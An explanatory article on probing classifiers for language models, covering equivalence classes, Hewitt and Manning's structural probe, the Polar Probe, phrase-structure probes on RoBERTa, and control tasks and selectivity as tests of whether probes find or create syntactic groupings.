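# Do probes find linguistic representations in language models, or only classes of model states?

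## What a probe does and what an equivalence class is

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a language model's internal activity. The property is often grammatical, such as whether a word is a verb or belongs to a noun phrase (a phrase built around a noun or pronoun, such as "the old dog"). Probing began in research on language, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of AI models, counts it among the most widely used tools in the field. When a probe succeeds, researchers often conclude that the model represents the property. Critics object that the success shows only that a classifier can sort the model's internal states into groups that correspond to the property.

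In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) trained a probe on the language model RoBERTa to label each word with the kind of phrase around it and the word's place in that phrase. On sentences outside its training set, the probe gave the right label 90.7% of the time across all kinds of phrase, not just noun phrases. Does RoBERTa have a representation of noun phrases, even though it learned only from unlabelled text?

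### From text to activation states

A language model first splits a text into tokens, many of which are whole words and others fragments. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". The model assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then repeatedly recomputes that vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer mixes information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each token, attention computes a weighted combination of the vectors of other tokens, with weights that depend on the text. After a few layers, the vector for "dog" therefore depends on the surrounding words as well as on "dog" itself.

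An activation state is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer while processing a text. The same word has different activation states in different sentences and at different layers. Arps and colleagues used the base version of RoBERTa, which has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers. They gave their probe the numbers from all layers together, and when RoBERTa had split a word into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

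### Where the labels come from

The labels come from linguistics, which has two main ways of drawing the structure of a sentence. A phrase-structure tree groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. For "The old dog chased a cat" the grouping, written with brackets, is:

[S [NP The old dog] [VP chased [NP a cat]]]

Here S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase. A dependency tree links each word directly to the word it depends on, without any phrases. "The" and "old" depend on "dog", and "dog" depends on "chased" as its subject.

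| Word | Place in its shortest phrase | Word it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The | begins a noun phrase | dog |
| old | inside a noun phrase | dog |
| dog | ends a noun phrase | chased (as subject) |
| chased | begins a verb phrase | none (root of the tree) |
| a | begins a noun phrase | cat |
| cat | ends a noun phrase | chased (as object) |

The two kinds of tree overlap but are not equivalent. In the dependency tree, "dog" and everything that depends on it form the phrase "the old dog". The same procedure fails for the verb phrase "chased a cat", because everything in the sentence depends on "chased", including the subject. Arps and colleagues measured the overlap on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences with trees that annotators have drawn and checked. 97% of the word groups in the dependency trees also occur in the phrase-structure trees, but only 54% of the groups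 in the phrase-structure trees occur in the dependency trees. Researchers have built probes for both kinds of tree. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* describes the best-known probe for dependency trees, the structural probe, which recovers a tree from distances between word vectors.

The middle column of the table follows the labelling scheme of Arps and colleagues. A word can belong to several phrases at once, and they label it by the shortest. In "the dog in the park", the word "in" is labelled "prepositional phrase", for "in the park", although it also lies inside the larger noun phrase. When their probe labels a state "noun phrase", the label means that the shortest phrase around the word is a noun phrase.

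### Training and testing a probe

The usual probe is linear. It takes an activation state h and computes a score for each label with the formula Wh + b, where W is a table of weights with one row per label and b is a list of constants. It then outputs the label with the highest score. To train the probe, researchers show it many activation states with the annotators' labels and adjust W and b until it makes few errors. Arps and colleagues used 10,000 sentences for this. The language model does not change during training. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) explain in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that they froze their model because training could otherwise rearrange its internal states to suit the probing task, and the probe would then measure the effects of its own training.

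The test uses 2,500 sentences that were not in the probe's training data. A probe could do well on its training sentences by memorising them, and held-out sentences remove the simplest form of that problem. If accuracy on the held-out sentences is high, the property is decodable from the activation states.

Probes can be linear or nonlinear. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained one of each on every layer of its models, using a small neural network as the nonlinear probe, to predict a word's base form and its inflection (plural or past tense, for example). The linear probe can separate labels only with flat boundaries, while the network can also use curved ones. If the network is much more accurate, that suggests the property is present but not encoded linearly. The choice of probe therefore limits which groupings an experiment can find.

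### Partitions and equivalence classes

A partition divides a set into groups so that every member belongs to exactly one group, as when one sorts people by month of birth. The corresponding relation between members, here "born in the same month as", is an equivalence relation. Such a relation meets three conditions:

- Everything stands in the relation to itself.
- If a stands in it to b, then b stands in it to a.
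- If a stands in it to b and b to c, then a stands in it to c.

"Born within a week of" fails the last condition, since Ann may be born within a week of Ben, and Ben within a week of Carl, while Ann and Carl are born ten days apart. Nearness in general fails it for the same reason. An equivalence class is the set of everything equivalent to a given member, and the classes of an equivalence relation always form a partition.

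Every probe f defines an equivalence relation on activation states. Two states h and h′ are equivalent when f(h) = f(h′), that is, when the probe gives them the same label. This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive because having the same label is, whatever the labels are. The class of h is the set of all vectors with the label f(h), so there are as many classes as there are labels that the probe assigns to at least one vector.

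Suppose an activation state had two numbers instead of 768. One linear probe assigns the label NP when the first number is greater than zero and ignores the second, so it puts (2, 5) and (2, −3) in the same class. If we rotate the probe's direction by 45 degrees, it assigns NP when the sum of the two numbers is greater than zero. The sums are 7 and −1, so the two points now fall into different classes.

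| Activation state | Probe on the first number | Rotated probe |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | NP | NP |
| (2, −3) | NP | not NP |
| (−1, 4) | not NP | NP |
| (−3, −1) | not NP | not NP |

Both columns are valid partitions of the same four points, and the distances between the points don't determine which is better. The probe on the first number groups (2, 5) with (2, −3), even though (2, 5) is much closer to (−1, 4). A reason to prefer one partition must come from the annotators' labels or from what the model goes on to compute.

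Real probes can be nearly this simple. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applied a probe that consists of a single direction to 25 models. The direction is the average activation state for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones, and the probe measures how far a new sentence's state lies along this direction. When each state has 768 numbers, the result depends on one direction and not on the other 767, so two states in the same class may have very little else in common.

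A probe with random weights partitions the space as completely as a trained one does, so we learn nothing about the model from the existence of the classes alone. We learn about it from the probe's accuracy on held-out text, which is the rate at which the probe and the annotators sort words into the same classes. The probe sorts vectors rather than words, but the model assigns a vector to every word in a sentence, so sorting the vectors also sorts the words. In the RoBERTa experiment, the two sortings disagreed on about one word in eleven.

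The two kinds of group are easy to confuse, partly because "equivalence class" can refer to either. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic equivalence classes" for groups of sentences. In one of these classes, the sentences share their abstract syntactic form while their words and meanings vary. Sentences are grouped by a linguistic criterion, regardless of their positions in any model's activation space. A probe's classes contain vectors, grouped by the probe's output.

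### Four claims in one sentence

BERTology is the informal name for research into what BERT, a transformer that Google published in 2018, and its successors encode internally. In *A Primer in BERTology*, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT and devoted a chapter to what knowledge it has. Much of the field adopted similar wording. Tenney and colleagues, for example, wrote that BERT "represents the steps of the traditional NLP pipeline", meaning a sequence of analyses from parts of speech through parsing to working out which expressions refer to the same thing. Such work has long since extended beyond BERT. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), for instance, tested 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

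A sentence like "BERT represents noun phrases" can express any of four claims:

- The category is decodable. A probe can recover it from activation states on new text.
- The model uses the grouping. Whether a state falls inside or outside the class makes a difference to what the model computes next.
- The grouping is the linguistic category. The class that the probe picks out sorts words as noun phrases because it is that category, and not because it is another one with similar boundaries.
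- The states are about the category. A state in the class has the content that its word is in a noun phrase, and it could be wrong about that.

Experiments like the one on RoBERTa give good evidence that a property is decodable, but only relative to a method. In its account of the structural probe, Stanford NLP grants that probing answers only a "proxy question", whether the model encodes a phenomenon in a form that the chosen probe can extract. In *Schrödinger's Tree*, Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) describe the customary reasoning, in which researchers conclude from high held-out accuracy that a property is decodable, "i.e. that M learns it", where M is the model. This reasoning equates decodability with learning, which is a much stronger claim.

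A probe can decode a property from a model's vectors even if the model never uses that property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this to the way probes are trained. Researchers train the model on its own task, then train the probe separately on the model's vectors, and the model's task plays no part in the probe's score. For example, a powerful enough probe can decode whether a word has an even number of letters from any vector that identifies the word, but the model may never use that information. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged that their own probing results do not show how the model uses the patterns they found, or whether it uses them at all. Some evidence suggests that this gap between decoding and use exists for syntax. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models and found that syntactic features extracted by probing failed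 to predict how well the models did on tests of English grammar. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to grammatical behaviour, though some models may still use some of the decoded groupings.

A model might also use a grouping that only resembles the linguist's. Arps and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the model may have learned a different category that happens to predict the one under test. For example, a class of states for words that help to pick out a person or thing would match "noun phrase" across most English text, but not at the "it" of "it rained", which is a noun phrase and picks out nothing. This difference would barely affect a probe's average score. The researcher also supplies the category's name. Belinkov lists the need to choose a property beforehand among the limits of probing, and Buder-Gröndahl (2024), in *What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, reports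 the related criticism that the labels already presuppose a linguistic theory.

Aboutness is a different kind of requirement. RoBERTa's probe labelled one word in eleven wrongly. In any one of these cases, the probe may have drawn its boundary in a slightly wrong place while nothing was amiss in the model, or the model may have misanalysed the sentence, so that its state misrepresented the phrase. The accuracy figure counts both as errors. Anyone who holds that the states have content needs a way to tell the two apart, and philosophers have proposed several criteria for doing so.

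The dispute over probing concerns the steps from decodability to the other three claims. In *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Tommi Buder-Gröndahl argues that the problem arises before any evidence is considered, because the claim that models have linguistic representations is trivially true on some readings of "linguistic representation" and trivially false on others, and a reading that makes it neither is harder to find than one would expect.

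## How the structural probe reads syntax trees from activations

The probes described so far label words one at a time. A syntax tree is harder to recover because it links all the words of a sentence, while a language model computes a separate vector for each word. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for the tree in the distances between those vectors.

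Language models might learn tree structure because it helps them predict text. Stanford NLP gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food", which contains the string "the store was out of food" even though the chef is the one without food. A model that links "was" to "chef" rather than to "store" can better predict how the story continues.

### A tree as a set of distances

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "She reads books", both "she" and "books" depend on "reads", so each is one link from "reads" and two links from the other. If we know all these distances, we can redraw the tree by linking each pair of words at distance 1, though we can't tell from the distances which word in a pair depends on the other.

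We can't expect the distances between full activation states to match the tree, since the states also carry information about meaning, spelling and position. Hewitt and Manning therefore look for a linear map B that extracts the relevant part. B is a table of weights with k rows and one column for each number in the activation state, and it turns a state h into a shorter vector Bh with k numbers. The probe's estimate of the distance between words i and j is

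‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

To compute it, we subtract one state from the other, apply B, square each of the resulting numbers and add up the squares.

Suppose each activation state had only three numbers, and these were (1, 0, −4) for "she", (0, 0, 7) for "reads" and (0, 1, 5) for "books". If B drops the third number, it maps "she" to (1, 0), "reads" to (0, 0) and "books" to (0, 1).

| Pair of words | Links in the tree | Squared distance after B | Squared distance before B |
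|---|---|---|---|
| she, reads | 1 | 1 | 122 |
| reads, books | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| she, books | 2 | 2 | 83 |

Multiplying the word vectors by B makes the squared distances between them equal the tree distances exactly. Without this step, the third number in each vector dominates the distances, and "she" is closer to "books" than to the verb.

### Why the probe uses squared distances

The unsquared distance between "she" and "books" in this example is √2, or about 1.41, but the squared distance is 2, which matches the tree distance. The step from "reads" to "she" is perpendicular to the step from "reads" to "books", so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up, just as links along a path do.

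Plain distances could also fit this sentence, with the three words on a line and "reads" in the middle. They fail when a word has three dependents. In "She often reads books", "she", "often" and "books" all depend on "reads", so each would have to be at distance 1 from "reads" and distance 2 from the other two. Any two of them would then lie on exactly opposite sides of "reads", which is impossible for three points in any number of dimensions. Squared distances fit any tree exactly if each link has length 1 and a direction perpendicular to all the others. This takes n − 1 dimensions for a sentence of n words.

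Hewitt and Manning chose the squared distance because it worked better in their experiments, and they left explaining why to future work. They note as a drawback that it isn't a true distance, because going through a third point can give a smaller total. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the two steps through 1 add up to 2. This doesn't affect the trees, because squaring never changes which of two pairs is closer.

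### Training the probe and drawing the tree

To train the probe, Hewitt and Manning compare its distances with those in trees from the Penn Treebank. For a sentence of n words, the error is

(1/n²) Σ |d(w_i, w_j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²|

Here d(w_i, w_j) is the tree distance between words i and j, and the sum covers all pairs. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating. Training changes B in small steps that reduce the total error over all sentences.

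The same B has to work for every sentence. For a single sentence, a linear map can nearly always put twenty vectors of 1,024 numbers at any distances we like, whatever the model has computed. A B that also fits thousands of new sentences is much harder to find, so success on held-out text is informative.

Because the probe's distances on a new sentence are rarely whole numbers, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree instead of linking the words at distance 1. This tree is the set of links that connects all the words at the smallest total distance. *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes a standard way to find it, Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and repeatedly adds the shortest link from a word in the tree to a word outside it until every word is connected. In the example, the algorithm links "she" to "reads" and then "reads" to "books", each at a distance of 1.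 If B had put "books" at (1, 1) instead, "books" would be at squared distance 1 from "she" and 2 from "reads", and the algorithm would wrongly attach it to "she".

The main score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of links in the annotators' tree that the probe's tree also contains. The direction and grammatical type of a link don't affect the score. Even a tree that simply links each word to the next can score well above zero, because many of the annotators' links join neighbouring words. For example, "The old dog chased a cat" has five links, and such a tree contains three of them (old–dog, dog–chased and a–cat), so its UUAS is 60%.

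A second probe supplies the direction of each link. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) notes that the structural probe is two probes, one for distance and one for depth. The depth of a word is the number of links between it and the root of the tree, which is "reads" in "She reads books". Researchers train a separate map B so that the squared length ‖Bh‖² matches this number. Of two linked words, the deeper one depends on the other. The positions in the example also happen to give the right depths, with squared lengths of 0 for "reads" and 1 for both "she" and "books".

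### Which activation states give the same tree

A structural probe outputs a tree for a whole sentence, so each of its equivalence classes contains lists of activation states, one state per word. Two lists are in the same class when the probe outputs the same tree for both. We can work out from the formula how much lists in the same class can differ.

Take any vector v for which Bv = 0, and add it to the state of one word. For every other word j,

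B(h_i + v − h_j) = B(h_i − h_j) + Bv = B(h_i − h_j)

so no distance changes. In the example, v can be any vector of the form (0, 0, x), and the third number in the state for "she" could be four million instead of −4. Real probes leave a lot of room for such changes. If B has 64 rows and the states have 1,024 numbers, the vectors that B sends to zero fill at least 960 of the 1,024 dimensions. Each word can also receive a different vector of this kind.

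Adding the same vector c to every word's state also leaves the probe's distances unchanged, since (h_i + c) − (h_j + c) = h_i − h_j. The distance probe therefore depends only on where the states lie relative to one another. The depth probe lacks this property because it measures each word's distance from zero. Doubling every state multiplies all the squared distances by four, so they no longer equal the tree distances, but the minimum spanning tree stays the same.

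Different probes can be equivalent too. Let Q be a rotation of the k-dimensional space that B maps into. Rotations preserve lengths, so ‖QBx‖² = ‖Bx‖² for every vector x, and the probe QB gives the same distances as B on every sentence. Both probes therefore fit the training data equally well. At most, the data determine BᵀB, which is the same for both. The first number in Bh has no meaning of its own, because another equally good probe can spread its content over all k numbers.

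Rotation doesn't change the set of directions in activation space that B reads. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls this set the "syntactic subspace" and studies the positions of words within it in their own right. If anything in the model corresponds to the probe's trees, the best candidate is an arrangement of words in this subspace, rather than a single number or the state of a single word.

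### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, a model from 2018 that processes text with recurrent networks instead of attention. They compared the two with four baselines:

- The chain links each word to the next.
- ELMo's input vectors depend only on the spelling of each word and contain nothing about its context or position.
- The weighted average mixes the input vectors of all the words in the sentence, with weights that halve for each word of distance.
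- The untrained network passes the input vectors through a recurrent layer of the same size as ELMo's, but with random weights.

| States | UUAS (%) | Correlation with tree distances | Root of the tree found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's input vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| Weighted average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
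| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

The correlations are Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the distances and equal 1 when the orders agree. The most informative comparison is between ELMo's first layer and the untrained network, which scores 17 points lower. Both can mix information between words, but only ELMo has learned from text. The probe on the untrained network mostly produced chains with small deviations. Since the probe didn't learn to parse from the baselines, a probe with this formula can't do so from just any vectors that identify the words.

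Hewitt and Manning also varied the number of rows in B, which limits how many dimensions the probe can use. Accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 rows, although the full states have 768 or 1,024 dimensions. They found roughly the same limit for all three models and had no explanation for it. By the geometry above, 64 dimensions are enough in principle for an exact tree of up to 65 words.

Hewitt and Manning took the results as evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry". "Embedded" here means that distances between vectors approximate distances between words in the tree, and vector lengths approximate the words' depths. The scores support this claim fairly well, but "entire" is too strong, because a UUAS of 82.5% means three or four wrong links in a sentence with twenty. Some of the errors are also strange. In an example from Stanford NLP,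 the probe kept the subject close to its verb even with several nouns between them, but it attached "the" to a verb, which an ordinary parser would never do.

Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a more complex probe would almost certainly have scored higher. They chose to test a strict hypothesis, that a single linear map gives the distance between every pair of words, rather than build the best possible parser. This strictness makes their success more informative, but a failure would have told us little, since the model might encode trees in some other form.

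In *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision*, Manning, Clark and colleagues (2020) drew broader conclusions from this work and from a study of attention. They argue that understanding language requires "rich hierarchical structures that are never observed explicitly" in the text. They conclude that models trained only to predict missing words learn major aspects of this structure, and that a linear map captures tree distances well enough to approximately reconstruct the trees linguists usually assume. They think this helps explain why the models do so well on language tasks.

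The probe's scores show that syntax trees can be approximately reconstructed from the activations, but the explanation of the models' success also requires evidence that the models use the distances when they process a sentence.

### The Polar Probe

The distance probe can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because the two trees have the same shape, with each noun one link from the verb. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the missing information lies in the direction from one word to another. Its Polar Probe is also a linear map B, and it treats each link as an arrow, B(h_i − h_j). Training aims to make the arrows' lengths match the tree distances, as before. It also aims to make arrows parallel if they represent the same grammatical relation (two subject links,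 for example) and perpendicular if they represent different ones (a subject link and an object link).

The probe labels a new link with the relation whose average arrow is most nearly parallel to the link's own arrow. The head, which is the word the other word depends on, is the first word if the two arrows point the same way and the second if they point in opposite directions.

The two goals sometimes conflict, so a trained Polar Probe has to compromise between them. In "the old brown dog", both adjectives depend on "dog" through the same relation. If their arrows point the same way and both have length 1, "old" and "brown" end up at the same point, although they are two links apart in the tree.

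In practice, the compromise did not lower UUAS. The Polar Probe matched the structural probe on that measure and was much better at telling relations apart. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how reliably two links with the same relation were closer to parallel than two links with different relations, with chance at 50%.

| Vectors (Llama 2, Mistral and BERT-large, layer 16) | Links sorted by relation |
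|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 95% |
| Raw activation states | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar Probe on a model with random weights | 50% |

The raw states did better than the structural probe. According to Diego-Simón and colleagues, this is probably because words of the same part of speech cluster together, so steps from verbs to nouns tend to point in similar directions anyway. The structural probe's B is trained only on distances, so it discards some of this information. A property that is easy to read from a model's states can therefore be hard to read from the subspace that one probe has selected.

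A stricter score counts a link only if its two words, direction and relation are all correct. On this score, the Polar Probe reached 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B. BERT-large was the oldest and smallest of the three. It uses the words on both sides of each word, whereas the other two use only the preceding words, so their states for the start of a sentence can't reflect how it ends.

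Diego-Simón and colleagues conclude that language models learn a geometry that "explicitly represents" the main structures of linguistic theory. They define a representation as information that one can read out linearly. Their results are nearly enough to establish representation in this sense, because they tested a linear readout. The definition does not require that the model use the information or that its states be capable of misrepresenting the sentence. They also acknowledge that the method is supervised and retrieves a structure that linguists already know. If a model grouped relations in a way that no annotation scheme does, the Polar Probe would not discover it.

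### Other structures and newer models

The method can be applied to any set of items with defined distances between them. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón et al., 2026) applies it to vowels, noun meanings and syntax. For vowels, the distances reflect how differently a speaker articulates them. For noun meanings, they come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. For syntax, they come from dependency trees that follow Universal Dependencies (UD), a widely used annotation scheme.

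For syntax, the correlation between the probe's distances and the tree distances was 0.82 for Llama-2-13B and 0.81 for Pythia-1.4B, which is about a ninth of the size. Beyond a modest size, larger text models scored hardly any better. Even a speech model with 94 million parameters, trained only on recordings, reached 0.76, although part of such a score comes from word order alone. Noun meanings were much harder to recover, with a best correlation of 0.41, again for Llama-2-13B.

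Orhan and colleagues state that their approach "reduces the notion of 'representation'" to squared distances in a subspace. They also question whether matching every distance is the right test. A model may benefit from placing "dog" precisely in relation to "cat" but gain nothing from placing it precisely in relation to "river". They therefore tried a probe that has to recover only which items are connected, and it reconstructed the connections better than the distance probe did. Some of the structural probe's errors may thus come from requiring exact distances.

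The original method has changed little. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* used a matrix B with 64 rows and the 2019 formulas for distance and error, but with UD trees instead of the Penn Treebank. The probe's weaknesses have also persisted. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that the probe is less accurate for links between distant words and links deep in the tree, although overall it still beats raw activations and a chain linking adjacent words.

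The broadest comparison of models concerns single words rather than trees. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tested 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, in six languages. A linear probe recovered a word's inflection with 90 to 100% accuracy at every layer in most languages, though accuracy was somewhat lower in Turkish. Accuracy for the base form ("walk" for "walked") started at 80 to 100% and declined in later layers. Among the English models, DeBERTa-v3-Large had the steepest decline, from 90% to 30%.

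Li and Subramani also trained probes on meaningless labels, giving each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. For inflection, probes were 40 to 60 percentage points more accurate on the real labels than on the random ones in most languages, while for base forms there was almost no difference. They infer that models learn general rules for inflection and memorise base forms. But the comparison is more direct evidence about the probe, which has to learn thousands of base forms, many of them rare, one by one, however the model stores them.

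The consistency across so many models suggests that decodable inflection is normal in language models and not peculiar to BERT. Li and Subramani caution that their probes detect only correlations. They also edited activations to change the inflection a probe would predict. The probe's predictions nearly always changed, but Li and Subramani did not test whether the model's own output did.

### Probing for phrases

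None of these probes picks out noun phrases. A dependency tree has a node for each word but none for phrases, so it has no "noun phrase" label for a probe to match. We can try to construct the phrase from the links. In "The old dog chased a cat", removing the link between "dog" and "chased" leaves two groups, "the old dog" and "chased a cat". The distances alone don't show which group depends on the other, so we also need the depth probe. Even then, we can call "the old dog" a noun phrase only because we know that "dog" is a noun, and the structural probe doesn't identify parts of speech. So even a perfect UUAS wouldn't give us a class of states for words in noun phrases.

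Hewitt and Manning saw an advantage in working with distances because linguists disagree about which word is the head of some phrases, for example whether "the" depends on "dog" or "dog" on "the". Choosing a different head changes a few distances but leaves the tree's overall shape much the same, so the probe can succeed without settling the question. This tolerance also makes the probe less useful for finding out what a model treats as a noun phrase.

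Arps and colleagues probed for phrases directly, partly because dependency trees lack nearly half of the groups in phrase-structure trees. They set two tasks besides the labelling task described earlier. In one, the probe receives the states of two words and must name the smallest phrase containing both. For "old" and "dog" the answer is "noun phrase", and for "dog" and "chased" it is "sentence". The probe chose the correct label out of 28 for 84.4% of pairs. It reached 66.5% with only the left-hand word's state and 40.8% with only the right-hand word's, which means that much of the information comes from combining the two states.

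The other task was to rebuild the whole phrase-structure tree. For each pair of neighbouring words, linear probes predict the smallest phrase that contains both and how many levels higher or lower it is than the phrase for the previous pair. For "The old dog chased a cat", the correct answers are:

| Neighbouring words | Smallest phrase containing both | Change in level |
|---|---|---|
| The, old | noun phrase | (start) |
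| old, dog | noun phrase | same |
| dog, chased | sentence | one up |
| chased, a | verb phrase | one down |
| a, cat | noun phrase | one down |

These answers determine the tree, except for single-word phrases, which another probe predicts. Arps and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of actual phrases that the probes find. The probes reached 82.6 on RoBERTa, compared with 51.4 on a version of BERT with random weights.

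The probes might have relied on meaning rather than syntax, since words that belong together in meaning often belong to the same phrase. To test this, Arps and colleagues replaced words in the treebank with others that occur in the same grammatical contexts, turning "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V." into "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills". With two thirds of the words replaced in both training and test sentences, F1 fell from 82.6 to 72.8, still 28 points above the random model. The probes therefore recover most of the same structure even when the sentences make no sense. The drop could mean that the probes rely partly on meaning, or that some replacements made the sentences ungrammatical.

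These experiments bear much more directly on the claim that a model represents noun phrases, because "noun phrase" is one of the labels the probes predict. Probes for the labelling task did about as well with only 20 to 30% of the numbers in the activation state as with all of them, and it made little difference which numbers Arps and colleagues kept. Many probes that read different parts of the state therefore sort words in nearly the same way, so such a class is only loosely tied to any particular part.

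The models themselves are less alike. The probes rebuilt some sentences' trees well from RoBERTa but not from XLNet, another transformer, and the scores for the two models had a correlation of only 0.52. Chance variation in the probes probably doesn't explain this, since two sets of trees from RoBERTa matched each other with an F1 of 96.3. Arps and colleagues conclude that the models make different syntactic generalisations. The correlation compares scores, not trees, so it can't show whether the models differ over noun phrases in particular.

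## Whether the probe finds a grouping or creates it

A probe learns from labelled examples, which the language model never saw. When the probe sorts activation states accurately, it may therefore have learned the grouping from the labels rather than found it in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ask whether an accurate probe has "just learned the task", and point out that a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from states that preserve the whole input.

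The objection is that a flexible classifier can divide the same vectors into almost any groups, depending on the labels it is given, and that the model may not use those groups.

### How many arbitrary labels a linear probe can fit

This objection applies even to linear probes when the sample is small, although they can draw only flat boundaries. If three points in a plane don't lie on one line, a straight line can separate the "NP" points from the "not NP" points however we label them. A straight line can't always separate four points, for example when they are the corners of a square and only two opposite corners are labeled "NP".

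In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any two-way labelling of up to d + 1 points if they are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). The probe's score for a point h is w·h + b, which has d + 1 adjustable numbers: the d weights in w and the constant b. Requiring a score of +1 for every point labelled NP and −1 for every other point gives one linear equation per point. That makes at most d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns, and general position guarantees a solution. A probe with more than two labels has a separate row of weights for each label, and the same argument applies to each row.

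Each BERT-base state has 768 numbers, so a linear probe can fit any labels on 769 states, even random ones. A perfect score on a few hundred training words is therefore not evidence that the probe found a grouping. With 1,538 states, the probe can fit only half of all possible two-way labellings, and with tens of thousands it can fit almost none.

Researchers usually train on far more words than that, and they test on new sentences. If a coin flip had decided each state's label, nothing the probe learned would carry over, and it would do no better than chance on the new sentences. Testing on new sentences therefore rules out labels that are arbitrary for each state.

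Testing a probe on new sentences doesn't rule out memorising words. "Dog" occurs in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe can learn the usual label for "dog" and reuse it. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, measured how often this would give the right answer in 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of them. By their count, recalling the label of the same item from the training data, which needs no language model, would solve 97% of the Penn Treebank's part-of-speech test. For a dataset of phrase labels such as "noun phrase", the figure was 45%.

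Held-out testing also can't rule out that the probe computes the grouping itself. A probe that learned to compute whether a word has an even number of letters, for example, would work on new text too.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to measure how well a probe memorises. They introduced the method that Li and Subramani later used for inflection, a control task with a fixed random label for each word. For parts of speech, they draw the label from the 45 real tags, in proportion to how often each tag occurs. For instance:

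| Word in context | Real tag | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| a long *run* | noun | adjective |
| they *run* | verb | adjective |
| the *dog* | noun | preposition |
| my *dog* | noun | preposition |

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for a harder task, finding the word on which a given word depends. Here each vocabulary word receives one of three rules at random: it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The results are for the first layer of ELMo:

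| Probe | Task | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | Part of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | Part of speech | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Bilinear | Word it depends on | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | Word it depends on | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

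On parts of speech, the linear probe and the large network differ by only 0.1 points in accuracy, but the network learned the meaningless labels almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the network from 1,000 hidden units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to limit probes' capacity, but it did not reliably help.

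Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the control labels, and the geometry above suggests why. ELMo's states have 1,024 numbers, so if a word had the same state wherever it occurred, a linear probe could memorise arbitrary labels for 1,025 words. The thousand most common words make up most of ordinary English text, so the probe could label most of it correctly by memorising their labels.

The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The large network often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the annotators treat it as singular, and the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined two separate cues, that the word is a name and that it looks plural, into a distinction of its own. If so, this is a small case of a probe creating a grouping.

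Selectivity can change how we rank layers. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, barely above the 96.3% it reached on an untrained network. But its selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang explain that the identity of a word is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe there has to rely on something else.

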